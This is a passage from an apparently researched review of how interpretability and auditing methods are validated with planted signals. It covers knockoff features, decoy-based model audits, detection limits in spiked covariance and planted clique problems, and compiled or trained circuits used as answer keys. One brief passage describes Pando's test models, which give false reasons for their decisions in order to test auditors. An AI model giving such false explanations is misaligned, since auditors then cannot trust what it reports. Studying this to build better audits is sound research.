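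Enkhbayar describes this as the first use of knockoffs in mechanistic interpretability, though *NeuCEPT* (2022) had already used them to pick out important neurons from their activations. *DeepROCK* (2023) instead used them to find which inputs to a network matter and how they interact.

The paper concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about the task and 75% are noise or spurious. The 75% figure doesn't follow, because a feature with a real effect can miss the cutoff if that effect is too weak to detect. The paper also interprets features with strongly negative scores as misleading, but some features with no effect will have negative scores by chance.

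The 10% FDR is also uncertain. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as if the features followed a normal distribution, so a knockoff is almost never exactly zero. But the feature with the third-highest score is active on only 5% of the inputs. This makes it easy to tell apart from its knockoff, so comparing their scores may not be fair. Even if the FDR is correct, the method only shows that a feature is associated with positive or negative reviews, not that the model uses it.

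Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, tests whether a model uses a feature by removing the feature and measuring the effect. The evidence for each feature is an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if the feature has no effect, so a large value is unlikely to be due to chance. On a task where GPT-2 small has to work out which person receives something, this method selected six of 89 candidate features at a false discovery rate (FDR) of 5%, while model-X knockoffs selected none. But if Khera used knockoff+ at the same 5%, it could only have selected either no features or at least 20, so it would have missed a group of six however good the knockoffs were.

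*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) plants false features to check a common way of naming features, which is to find a concept that is unusually frequent when the feature is active. The test rejected all 16 false features, which included random directions and features that were almost never active. The researchers then removed real features that had passed the test from the model, one at a time. Only 45% of these removals harmed the model's predictions specifically on the named concept, compared with 0.5% for matched control features.

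The 16 false features were probably too easy to reject. Even those made by adding noise to a real feature kept little of that feature's link to the concept. Rejecting all 16 would also be compatible with a false acceptance rate of up to about 17%. The other 55% of the real features aren't necessarily false, because the removal test can miss real effects.

The same kind of check did expose a bad test elsewhere in the paper. The researchers proposed 20 false mappings between the internal activations of two language models, and a standard test accepted 12 of them. One of the test's two criteria was a similarity score that doesn't depend on the mapping.

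### Decoys in model audits

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, use decoys to find out which kinds of question a language model gets wrong. Their procedure, JANUS, compares the model's error rate on questions with and without each of a list of yes/no properties, such as whether the question is long. It makes decoys by shuffling each property's labels among the questions, uses them to set a cutoff for selecting properties, then checks the selected properties on new questions.

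In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to look up codes in a set of linked tables. The researchers deliberately made some questions harder by requiring three lookups instead of one. The model got 65% of these wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others, and JANUS detected the difference. JANUS reported no patterns on two public benchmarks, but the benchmarks could still contain differences of 5 to 15 percentage points, which it rarely detected in simulations.

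Repantis and colleagues also shuffled the model's errors to remove any real patterns, so every finding had to be false. With the properties from one benchmark, JANUS selected something in 23% of trials, although its target was 10%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to set a cutoff for p-values, did so in 4.6%. The check on new questions lowered these rates to 8.5% and 1.4%.

The formula in JANUS leaves out the extra 1, which probably explains much of this. The benchmark had 41 properties, and JANUS used 100 decoys. If none of the properties matter, the largest of the 141 differences belongs to a real property about 29% of the time. No decoy then reaches that value, so the estimated error is zero and JANUS selects the property. Using 1,000 decoys lowered the share of trials with a false selection to about 10%.

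JANUS looks only for patterns in a model's errors, not for hidden behaviours or their internal causes. *Pando* comes closer to addressing those. Some of its models give false reasons for their decisions, naming inputs that play no part in the planted rule. These inputs can show whether a false explanation fools an auditor. But they attract more attention than other irrelevant inputs, so how often an auditor picks them wouldn't be a fair estimate of how often the auditor makes other mistakes.

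### Circuits

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used decoys or knockoffs to estimate what share of the components in a circuit are false. Researchers instead compare their findings with randomly chosen components. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tests whether a proposed circuit is more faithful to the model than a chosen share of random circuits. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) identifies attention heads that seem to link an identity to an item and cuts that link. It then does the same to an equal number of random heads from the same layers. It also uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, but to correct for testing several models.

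Testing a tool on a completely random network, as in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, can show that the tool invents findings, but it can't show how many of the tool's findings in a trained network are invented.

Comparisons with random heads or circuits show whether a group of components matters more than a random group. If only 16 of 20 reported heads contributed to the task, the group would still easily beat 20 random heads. To estimate how many of the reported heads are useless, researchers would need decoys that the tool is as likely to select by mistake as a real head that plays no part in the task.

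## When is a planted signal too weak for any method to find?

When a method misses a planted signal, the method may be poor, or the data may not hold enough information for any method to succeed. The test alone can't show which is true. In the Golden Spike experiment, for example, the best analysis found none of the RNAs raised by 20%, and perhaps no analysis of three arrays per condition could have found them. A limit of detection like the one for ERCC controls shows only where the tested methods stopped working.

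For some simple models, statisticians have calculated the strength below which no method can find a signal. They have also described signals that can be found in principle, but not by any known program in a reasonable time.

### One direction hidden in noise

Suppose each sample is a list of *p* random noise values, each with variance 1. An experimenter picks one direction in this *p*-dimensional space and adds variance *t* along it, raising the variance there to 1 + *t*. Statisticians call this the spiked covariance model, a name unrelated to neural spikes or spike-ins. An analyst then tries to recover the direction from *n* samples, usually with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA returns the direction in which the samples vary most, called the leading principal component.

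PCA can miss a planted direction because noise also varies more in some directions than in others by chance. These chance differences are large when there are about as many dimensions as samples. If the noise has a true variance of 1 in every direction, the largest variance measured in *p* dimensions with *n* samples is about (1 + √*g*)², where *g* = *p*/*n*. For *g* = 1 that is 4, so PCA can easily miss a planted direction with a true variance of 1.9.

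*High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the standard result for large *p* and *n*. If *t* is no more than √*g*, the leading principal component carries no information about the planted direction. If *t* is larger, the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions tends to

(1 − *g*/*t*²) / (1 + *g*/*t*)

A value of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means a right angle. With *g* = 1, a signal of *t* = 0.9 is below the threshold, so PCA finds nothing. A signal of *t* = 2 gives (1 − 1/4) / (1 + 1/2) = 0.5, so the estimate is 45 degrees off.

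*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) simulates 1,000 samples in 500 dimensions with planted signals of 1.5 and 0.5, where the threshold is 0.71. By the formulas, the stronger signal should produce a squared cosine of 0.58 and a largest variance of about 3.3, compared with 2.9 for pure noise. The weaker signal should not stand out from the noise.

More samples lower the threshold. PCA can't recover a signal of *t* = 0.9 from 1,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions, but with 10,000 samples the squared cosine between the recovered and planted directions is 0.79. The threshold is sharp only for very large datasets. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) points out that at any fixed size, the chance of losing the direction rises gradually as the signal weakens.

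### Whether a better method would help

In *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I*, Perry, Wein and colleagues (2018) distinguish detection (deciding whether the data contain a planted direction) from recovery (estimating that direction better than chance). If the planted direction is equally likely to be any direction, no method can do either below the PCA threshold.

Some weak evidence of the signal remains even then. With *g* = 1, a signal of *t* = 0.9 raises the total variance of the data by 0.9 on average, but the total also fluctuates by about 1.4 between datasets. If half of the datasets contained the signal, an analyst who guessed from the total would be right about 62% of the time. Adding samples and dimensions in equal numbers wouldn't improve that accuracy.

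These limits assume that the analyst knows nothing about the direction. If the direction involves only a few of the *p* numbers, other methods can sometimes detect it below the PCA threshold. However, Perry and colleagues note that in several such cases the only known methods are very slow.

An analyst who is told the direction can easily detect the signal. With 1,000 samples and *t* = 0.9, the measured variance along that direction would be about 20 standard errors above 1, whether there are ten dimensions or a thousand. An experimenter can therefore confirm that a planted signal is present by checking its direction, even if no method could find it without knowing that direction.

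### Findable in principle, but not quickly

The planted clique is the best-known example of a signal that can be found, but apparently not quickly. The problem starts with *n* points, called vertices, and a coin toss for each pair decides whether they are connected. Then *k* vertices chosen at random are all connected to each other, which makes them a clique. The task is to find these *k* vertices.

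Cliques also form by chance, and the largest of these has about 2 log₂ *n* vertices. Checking every possible set of vertices would reveal a larger planted clique. With 10,000 vertices, the formula gives 27, which is somewhat high, since the expected number of chance cliques with even 22 vertices is only about 0.0025.

However, there are about 10⁸⁰ sets of 27 vertices. A program that drops a set as soon as it contains an unconnected pair would still have to check about 10²⁰ smaller cliques, and that number grows faster than any fixed power of *n*.

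Fast algorithms need a much larger clique, of around √*n* vertices, or 100 here. An ordinary vertex has about 5,000 connections, give or take 50. Belonging to a clique of 100 adds about 50 more, which is no bigger than the random variation, so picking the vertices with the most connections works only for cliques of several hundred. Spectral methods, which are closely related to PCA, combine the evidence from all the connections and can detect a clique of about 100.

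Better algorithms have lowered the constant in front of √*n*, but the clique size they need still grows as √*n*. Kunisky and Mao (2026) report in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* that an algorithm from 2015 needs a clique of about 0.61√*n* vertices. Their own algorithm needs 0.33√*n* and takes somewhat longer to run.

| Vertices | Findable in principle | √*n* | 2015 algorithm | Kunisky and Mao |
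|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 27 | 100 | 61 | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 607 | 332 |
| 100,000,000 | 53 | 10,000 | 6,065 | 3,320 |

The theorems describe very large graphs, so the figures for 10,000 vertices are only rough. Kunisky and Mao also show that an algorithm can find a clique of 0.15√*n* vertices in time that grows roughly as *n*^3.25. At 10,000 vertices, that clique would have 15 vertices, fewer than the largest cliques that form by chance, so the result doesn't apply at that size. The gap between the smallest clique that any method can find and the smallest that a fast algorithm can find is small at 10,000 vertices but grows quickly with *n*.

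### Whether the gap is real

The planted clique conjecture holds that no polynomial-time algorithm can find cliques of size *n*^0.49, or of *n* raised to any other power below one half. An algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Nobody has proved the conjecture, but Kunisky and Mao cite decades of failed attempts to find such an algorithm, along with proofs that several broad families of algorithms fail. One family is the low-degree polynomials, which are sums of products of a few data entries at a time, such as a count of the triangles in a graph.

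Some of this evidence has weakened. Researchers had conjectured that if low-degree polynomials fail on a problem with enough symmetry and some added noise, every fast algorithm fails too. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) disproved this with a family of random graphs that low-degree polynomials can't distinguish from noise but a simple, fast test can, though that test doesn't find planted cliques. *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures* (Carpentier and Verzelen, 2026) discusses Mao's result and still regards the failure of low-degree polynomials as one of the most convincing signs that a problem is hard.

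Other beliefs about hardness proved false in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about logic puzzles that supported many other results. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) lists further central hypotheses that researchers using AI refuted within weeks. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) cautions that the consequences people drew from a false hypothesis may still be true. These hypotheses also concern a problem's hardest cases, while planted clique concerns typical random ones.

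The planted clique conjecture was still open when Kunisky and Mao wrote in September 2026, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of OpenAI's results in theoretical computer science from October, has no entry on it. But the claim that no fast method can find a signal is much less secure than the claim that the data don't contain enough information to find it, which mathematicians can prove.

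### How strong to make a control

Suppose two tools both use PCA, but one of them wastes half of its samples. For data with as many samples as dimensions, *g* is then 1 for the better tool and effectively 2 for the wasteful one. Their squared cosines would be:

| Planted strength *t* | Better tool | Wasteful tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
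| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The tools would look equally good in a test at *t* = 100 and equally useless at *t* = 0.9, so only tests at strengths in between show which is better. The cell-analysis challenge that Weber and colleagues mention had the same weakness.

A single intermediate strength isn't enough either. At *t* = 1.2 the wasteful tool seems worthless, although it works reasonably well on stronger signals. A dose series avoids this problem, and the experimenter doesn't need to know the threshold in advance. The strongest dose should be one that every working tool detects, to confirm that the test itself works.

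Difficulty also depends on the amount of data. A signal of *t* = 1 is impossible to recover with half as many samples as dimensions, but fairly easy with ten times as many. Two laboratories that plant signals of the same strength may therefore run tests of very different difficulty.

### Limits for features in a network

Interpretability researchers would like similar limits for the features of a language model. The usual theoretical model assumes, as SAEs do, that the activations on any one input are a sum of a few feature directions. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap and the features interfere with each other.

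Much of the theory assumes that the directions are already known and concerns how many dimensions a network needs for the feature values to be recoverable. That number depends on the reading method, or decoder. For example, two features can share one dimension if one pushes the activation up and the other pushes it down. If they are rarely active together, the sign shows which one is active, and a decoder that treats positive and negative numbers separately recovers both almost perfectly. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a linear decoder, which can only multiply the activation by a constant and add another constant, explains at most half of the variance of each feature, so a linear tool can fail here even though the information is present.

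*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) notes that for *m* features with at most *k* active at once, about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough for a nonlinear decoder. A linear decoder that must work for every combination of active features needs nearly *k*². With 100,000 features and 50 active at once, that is about 380 dimensions for the nonlinear decoder and 2,500 for the linear one, ignoring constant factors. The linear figure is larger because it covers even the worst combinations. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log *m* is enough for a linear decoder to succeed on a given input with high probability.

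Discovering the directions is harder, and the spiked covariance model is only a partial guide. For example, four clusters of points to the north, south, east and west of the centre of a plane may be easy to see, but the points vary equally in every direction, so PCA can't single out any direction, however many points there are. Carpentier and Verzelen describe the same problem in *d* dimensions with 2*d* clusters.

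They also study randomly placed clusters that far outnumber the dimensions. This resembles a network with more features than dimensions in which exactly one feature is active at a time. With 1,000 clusters in 100 dimensions and little separation between them, their formulas suggest that about 14,000 samples contain enough information to group the points, but that low-degree polynomials would need about a billion. These figures ignore constants and slowly growing factors, but the gap is large enough to matter. A tool could miss features that are recoverable in principle, and perhaps no known fast tool would do better.

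Rare features cause a similar problem for PCA. With a million samples of 4,000-dimensional activations, the threshold is only 0.063. But a feature that is active on one input in 1,000, at five times the standard deviation of the noise, adds 0.025 to the variance along its direction, so PCA will miss it. The proof that no method can beat PCA doesn't cover this case, because the feature switches on and off instead of following a normal distribution. A method that looks for rare, strong activity, such as an SAE, might find it.

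Real activations also violate several assumptions behind these calculations. The spiked covariance model has equal noise in all directions, but the background to a feature planted in a language model consists largely of the model's other features. Many toy models treat features as independent, though in real text they often occur together, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) studies the effect of such correlations on how networks arrange features. Neighbouring words aren't independent samples, so a million activations may contain much less information than the formula assumes. Some features may not correspond to a single direction. These differences could make recovery easier or harder, so researchers can't take a real model's detection limit directly from a theorem.

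Even in toy models, an apparent limit on recovery can have another cause. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes small networks trained to represent between 20 and 160 features in 20 hidden units. Rare features seemed to share dimensions even in a configuration with enough dimensions for all of them. The cause was too little training. Networks learn rare features more slowly because those features appear in few batches, but every network was trained for the same number of steps. Anyone who plants rare features should check whether more training improves the score before concluding that the features can't be recovered.

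## Do circuit-finding tools recover a mechanism that was built in?

To check a circuit-finding tool component by component, testers need a network whose internal steps they already know. Training a network on data that follows a known rule isn't enough, because the network may learn a different rule that fits the data just as well. Researchers have instead set the weights by hand, compiled them from a program, or trained a network to carry out each step in a chosen component.

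### A clue in the data is not enough

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell two images apart. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left, and the other had a round object in the centre and another at the lower right. The network classified both correctly. The researchers then tested it on four images, each containing only one of these objects. It classified both images with an edge object correctly, but only one of the two with a central object, which is no better than guessing. The network had learned to ignore the central objects, so an answer key that listed them alongside the edge objects would have been wrong.

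With two training images, the experiment can only show that this happens, not how often. It was still reason enough for Zhang and colleagues to build their next network without any training. Given an image with patches of several colours, this network reports which colour covers the most pixels. Its basic operation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For whole numbers, the expression

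ReLU(ReLU(*x* − 4) − ReLU(*x* − 5))

is 1 if *x* is greater than 4 and 0 otherwise. For example, *x* = 9 gives 5 − 4 = 1. Subtracting the matching test for "greater than 5" leaves a detector that gives 1 only when *x* is exactly 5. Three such detectors, for the red, green and blue values of a pixel, recognise one colour, and later layers count the matching pixels. The finished network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, and its designers know exactly which pixels matter.

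They used it to test attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to the output. One popular method, integrated gradients, compares the image with a blank one. It failed when the blank image was black, a common default, but passed when the blank matched the true background, a very dark grey. For an ordinary network, nobody knows which blank image is right. Zhang and colleagues treat a failure as stronger evidence than a pass, because a method that supposedly works on any network of this type should work on this one, but a method that passes here could still fail on others.

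### Compiling a program into weights

Attribution methods describe only which inputs matter. Circuit-finding tools aim to recover the steps between input and output, so testing them requires a model whose steps are known. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Every layer reads from a list of numbers at each position and adds its results to that list.

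One of their programs calculates what fraction of the letters so far are x. It has three steps:

1. At each position, write 1 if the letter is x and 0 if it isn't.
2. Select that position and all the earlier ones.
3. Average the ones and zeros over the selected positions.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | x | a | c | x |
| Result of step 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Final output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

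The compiler turns step 1 into an MLP, and steps 2 and 3 into a single attention head. The compiler multiplies the head's attention scores by 100 to make it take a plain average, so the selected positions share the attention almost equally and the others get almost none. The compiled network keeps 14 numbers at each position. Twelve describe the input, one holds the result of step 1, and one holds the final fraction. The network also has an attention layer and an MLP that do nothing, because the two types of layer have to alternate.

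This gives testers a complete answer key, but the weights are mostly zero, unlike those of a trained network. Each variable in the program also has its own reserved place in the activations at every layer, whereas trained networks probably reuse the same numbers for several purposes. Testers can read the variables directly off the activations, so a tool might succeed here for reasons that wouldn't help it on a trained network. Lindner and colleagues therefore call such tests "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

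They tried to make the networks more natural by training a conversion that squeezes the 14 numbers into fewer, without changing the other weights. Six numbers were enough for the program above. But when they compressed a network that sorts numbers, it gave nearly perfect answers while its intermediate activations no longer matched the original's, so the answer key no longer described exactly how it sorted. The original had a separate slot for each position a number could move to, and the compressed version seemed to store the position as a single number.

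### Training a network to follow the program

For INTERPBENCH, Gupta and colleagues started instead with an ordinary transformer. They assigned each step of a compiled program to one of its attention heads or MLPs, then trained the transformer until those parts behaved as the program required.

The training relies on swapping activations between two inputs. Suppose the first input to the program above is "x a c x" and the second is "a x x a". Replacing the result of step 1 on the first input with its result on the second makes the program average the second input's ones and zeros instead of the first's.

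| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output for the first input | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Step 1 on the second input | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output for the first input after the swap | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

A network that follows the program should give the same wrong answer when someone makes the same swap in the MLP assigned to step 1. If they make a swap in a part with no job, the output should stay correct. The training reduces three losses, each of which measures a gap between two outputs:

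- behaviour loss: the network's ordinary output against the correct one
- interchange loss: the network's output after a swap in an assigned part, against the program's output after the same swap
- strictness loss: the network's output after a swap in an unassigned part, against the correct output

An earlier method used only the first two, which left a gap. Gupta and colleagues illustrate it with a network of three parts, one of which is meant to compute 3*x* + 2. Suppose that part works perfectly, but the other two add *x* and −*x*. These terms cancel out, so the network gives the right answers and passes every swap in the assigned part. But when *x* = 1, replacing only the added *x* with its value for *x* = 4 changes the output from 5 to 8. The strictness loss penalises this. In the networks trained without that loss, some parts outside the circuit did affect the output.

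The strictness loss may have a loophole too, because Gupta and colleagues at first swapped only one unassigned part at a time. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, suspected that two unassigned attention heads could then compensate for each other, with a later layer using only the one that had not been swapped. They instead gave each unassigned part a 50% chance of being swapped, so sometimes all of them were swapped at once. Gupta and colleagues adopted this for the 69 networks they added later, but not for the 16 they mainly used to compare tools.

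In principle, the finished network has no unknown background, unlike a hybrid brain recording, but its answer key has two limits. It specifies what whole attention heads and MLPs do, but not how they do it. Parts outside the circuit can also still affect the output by adding a constant. Swapping in such a part's activation from another input changes nothing, because the constant is the same for both inputs, whereas replacing the activation with zeros removes the constant. In a network that compares the frequency of opening and closing brackets, swaps in the parts outside the circuit had practically no effect, but for half of those parts, replacing the activation with zeros changed at least 75% of the outputs.

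Even a correct circuit can do badly on a faithfulness test. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the planted circuit with average activations, the network that computes the fraction of x's almost never came within 0.05 of the correct answer. It came within 0.25 on 84% of the outputs, but that is a loose standard for a number between 0 and 1.

### How natural the trained networks are

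The simplest check on realism is to compare the weights. For the fraction program, Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in one layer with that of an ordinary network trained on the same task. The divergence from the ordinary network was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for their own.

Similar weights don't guarantee commutability, the term clinical laboratories use when a test responds to a reference material as it does to real samples. A second check by Gupta and colleagues came closer to testing this. They ran a circuit-finding tool at various settings on compiled networks, their own INTERPBENCH networks and ordinary ones. Each time, they replaced everything the tool had rejected and measured the remaining accuracy. Across settings, the results on ordinary networks had a correlation of 0.80 with those on INTERPBENCH networks and 0.57 with those on compiled ones.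 This is encouraging, but the ordinary networks were also tiny and each did only one task, whereas a real language model does thousands of tasks with the same components.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained several known circuits into one network, with all of them running through the same MLP. They hoped single neurons would serve unrelated tasks, as they often do in language models, but ran out of time to check.

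### How the tools ranked in 2024

Gupta and colleagues compared five circuit-finding methods on their 16 main networks. ACDC works backwards through the network, replacing one connection at a time and cutting those that make little difference. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every connection at once from gradients, which describe how the output responds to tiny changes. EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging the gradients over several points. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that selects what to keep, with one version for components and another for connections.

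The score was the AUC for ranking planted connections above the rest. ACDC did best, though its lead over EAP-IG was not statistically significant. Subnetwork probing on connections came a close third, and plain EAP was clearly last. ACDC also scored higher than subnetwork probing on components (*p* ≈ 0.0004), a difference that had not shown up in earlier comparisons.

Those comparisons had relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, such as one in GPT-2 small for predicting which person in a sentence receives something. Gupta and colleagues found that some attention heads outside that published circuit affect the output more than some inside it, so the circuit is a doubtful standard for judging circuit-finding tools.

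However, these 16 networks may have favoured ACDC. Their gradients were very small, perhaps because training had continued until the networks passed every swap. Small gradients could have worsened the results of plain EAP and subnetwork probing, which both depend on gradients. ACDC also works by replacing activations, much as the training did. The ranking is therefore better evidence about these networks than about language models.

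### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

The correct circuit in an ordinary language model is unknown, so researchers choose between circuits by their faithfulness scores. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the more faithful of two same-sized circuits is also the better one. They used ten INTERPBENCH networks and four tasks on pretrained models with published circuits. In one of these tasks, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with a later year than the one already mentioned.

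They gave each circuit two scores. The faithfulness score measured how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. To run a circuit alone, they replaced the signals on all other connections with activations from another prompt (resampling), with averages, or with zeros. The behaviour score measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 different prompts. For the year task, they counted valid years instead. The behaviour score always used resampling, so it stayed fixed when they changed the replacement method for the faithfulness score. They called a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the worse behaviour score had the higher faithfulness score.

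Their first experiment used no circuit-finding tool. They replaced some of the connections or heads in the published or planted circuits with others, keeping each circuit the same size. With resampling, they found misranked pairs of edited circuits in all 14 tasks, at rates from 0.7% to 16.3%. With zeros, the rate on the year task rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, about what random guessing would give. In an INTERPBENCH network that swaps neighbouring numbers in a list, zeros misranked the planted circuit against an edited one 72% of the time, and the preferred circuit agreed with the full model 61 percentage points less often on average. Resampling almost never misranked them. This is consistent with these networks containing leftover constants, which zeros remove and resampling doesn't.

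Geng and colleagues then ran four circuit-finding methods 30 times on each task, trimmed the resulting circuits to the size of the reference circuit, and compared those found by the same method.

| Method | Pretrained models, resampling | Average loss in misranked pairs (points) | Pretrained models, zeros | INTERPBENCH, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 | 44.1% | 7.2% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 | 37.6% | 2.5% |
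| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 39.9% | 8.4% |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 13.2% | 2.0 | 42.9% | 16.2% |

For pretrained models under resampling, between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs of circuits were misranked, but choosing the wrong circuit lost only one or two answers in a hundred on average. Each score used 100 prompts, so some of these misrankings are probably due to chance differences between nearly equal circuits.

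Others may come from the choice of measure. Suppose the full model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% is close to these probabilities but ranks the wrong answer first, while a circuit that gives 99% and 1% gets the order right but is much further off. The first circuit scores higher on faithfulness and the second on behaviour, but the second isn't obviously the better account of the model. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can disagree in this way. They also tried two other faithfulness scores, based on the margin between right and wrong answers, and these misranked similar shares of the pairs from pretrained models.

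Their explanation is that replacing the signals around a circuit changes the conditions in which it works, and that this disrupts some circuits more than others. To test this, they picked 100 misranked pairs of circuits whose behaviour differed by at least half a point and which were also misranked on the second set of prompts. They then restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits, at the same places for both members of a pair, and left the circuits unchanged. This reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts in 96 of the 100 cases. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

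This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the problem. How much they contribute is harder to say, because the researchers could try up to 50 sets of signals per case, and how strongly the 96 successes support the conclusion depends on how often the same search would overturn a correct ranking. Restored signals may also give a circuit information it couldn't have computed itself, so Geng and colleagues offer the procedure as a diagnosis, not as a better score.

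Zhang and colleagues had seen a related effect in their colour-counting network, where they knew the true ranking. A common test of attribution methods is to add pixels back in order of their supposed importance and watch the output. The ranking from this test had a correlation of 0.42 with the true one. When the researchers made the network react unpredictably to colours outside its design, as trained networks often do with unfamiliar inputs, the correlation dropped to 0.02.

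The main limitation of Geng and colleagues' study is that it judges circuits by how closely they match the full model's answers, not the planted mechanism. In nine of the ten INTERPBENCH networks, the circuits found by EAP-IG agreed with the full model more often than the planted circuit did, and in the tenth they tied. In a network that reverses its input, for example, the planted circuit agreed 97.8% of the time and the EAP-IG circuits 100%. One likely reason is that the planted circuit included every connection leaving its components, even those that did nothing useful, while EAP-IG could use the same number of connections but choose more useful ones.

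### When two circuits count as the same

In one INTERPBENCH network, the diagram of the planted circuit has 30 connections, but Geng and colleagues needed 587 to reproduce what its components do. A tool that returned exactly the 30 in the diagram would have a recall of 100% when scored against the diagram, but 5% when scored against the 587. Testers therefore have to decide which set of connections counts as correct before they score a tool.

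Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied such decisions in transformers trained to choose the next step of a short logical proof. They compared a normal network with one whose training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. The two networks' circuits overlapped little when compared by groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than random circuits, but the overlap between their ten top-scoring attention heads was high, which suggests that the networks share a mechanism.

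But many heads had equal scores, and a fixed rule decided which of them made the top ten. Suppose only three heads stand out in each network and the rest are tied. A rule that fills the other seven places in numerical order could pick the same seven heads in both networks, producing an overlap of about 70% from the tie-breaking alone. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

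Some of their results were less sensitive to these choices. They extracted several types of circuit from networks with different training histories. Within each type, the order of the circuits by size stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented the attention heads differently. They also found components that a network used for proofs combining several rules but not for single-rule proofs. Removing these components from the sparse network made it worse at the combined proofs but hardly affected the single-rule ones.

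Sheng and Fu planted the rules of the task but not the steps inside the network, so they can't tell which of two conflicting circuits is right. This leaves open whether a network has only one correct circuit. Their results are still a reason to report the tie-breaking rule and include a random baseline for every overlap score, even in tests with a planted circuit.

### Explaining what the parts do

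Researchers who find a circuit also want to know what each component does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested whether language model agents can work this out. They built a benchmark from 84 INTERPBENCH networks, whose programs specify the role of all 163 components. The agents are given the correct circuit, so the benchmark doesn't test whether they could have found it. For each component, they choose one of five labels, such as "aggregator" for one that combines information across positions, and write a short description. They also identify the overall task. Agents are less likely to remember the answers for these networks from a published paper than they would be for a famous circuit.

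The researchers' agent, HyVE, observes a component's activations, proposes a role for it, and writes code to test the proposal by intervening on the component. If the test fails, HyVE tries again, up to three times. The team ran it with four language models, two of which, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded the descriptions and task summaries. Only the lower of their two grades counted, partly to limit any bias towards a model's own answers.

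| Language model | Correct labels | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The label scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components have the same label, so an agent that always chose it would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best models earned only about 60% of the marks.

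The three stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations, but had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its experiments often tested only part of its proposal.

An agent can also identify the task correctly without learning much about the network. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It identified the task as often as HyVE did with the same language model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four others, it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. Task identification therefore tests knowledge of the network's behaviour, and the labels and descriptions are a closer test of whether the agent understands the mechanism.

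Khan and colleagues then tried HyVE on ten components that help Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, add three numbers. They worked out the reference answers themselves through targeted interventions, so these answers are less certain than planted ones. HyVE described eight components correctly with Claude and six with GPT-5.4. With Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the planted circuits, it got one right and seven wrong, often because it treated a signal that only correlated with the answer as a cause. Ten components from one circuit are too few to establish a new ranking, but they give reason to doubt that the ranking on planted circuits carries over to ordinary models.

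## Do sparse autoencoders recover features that were planted?

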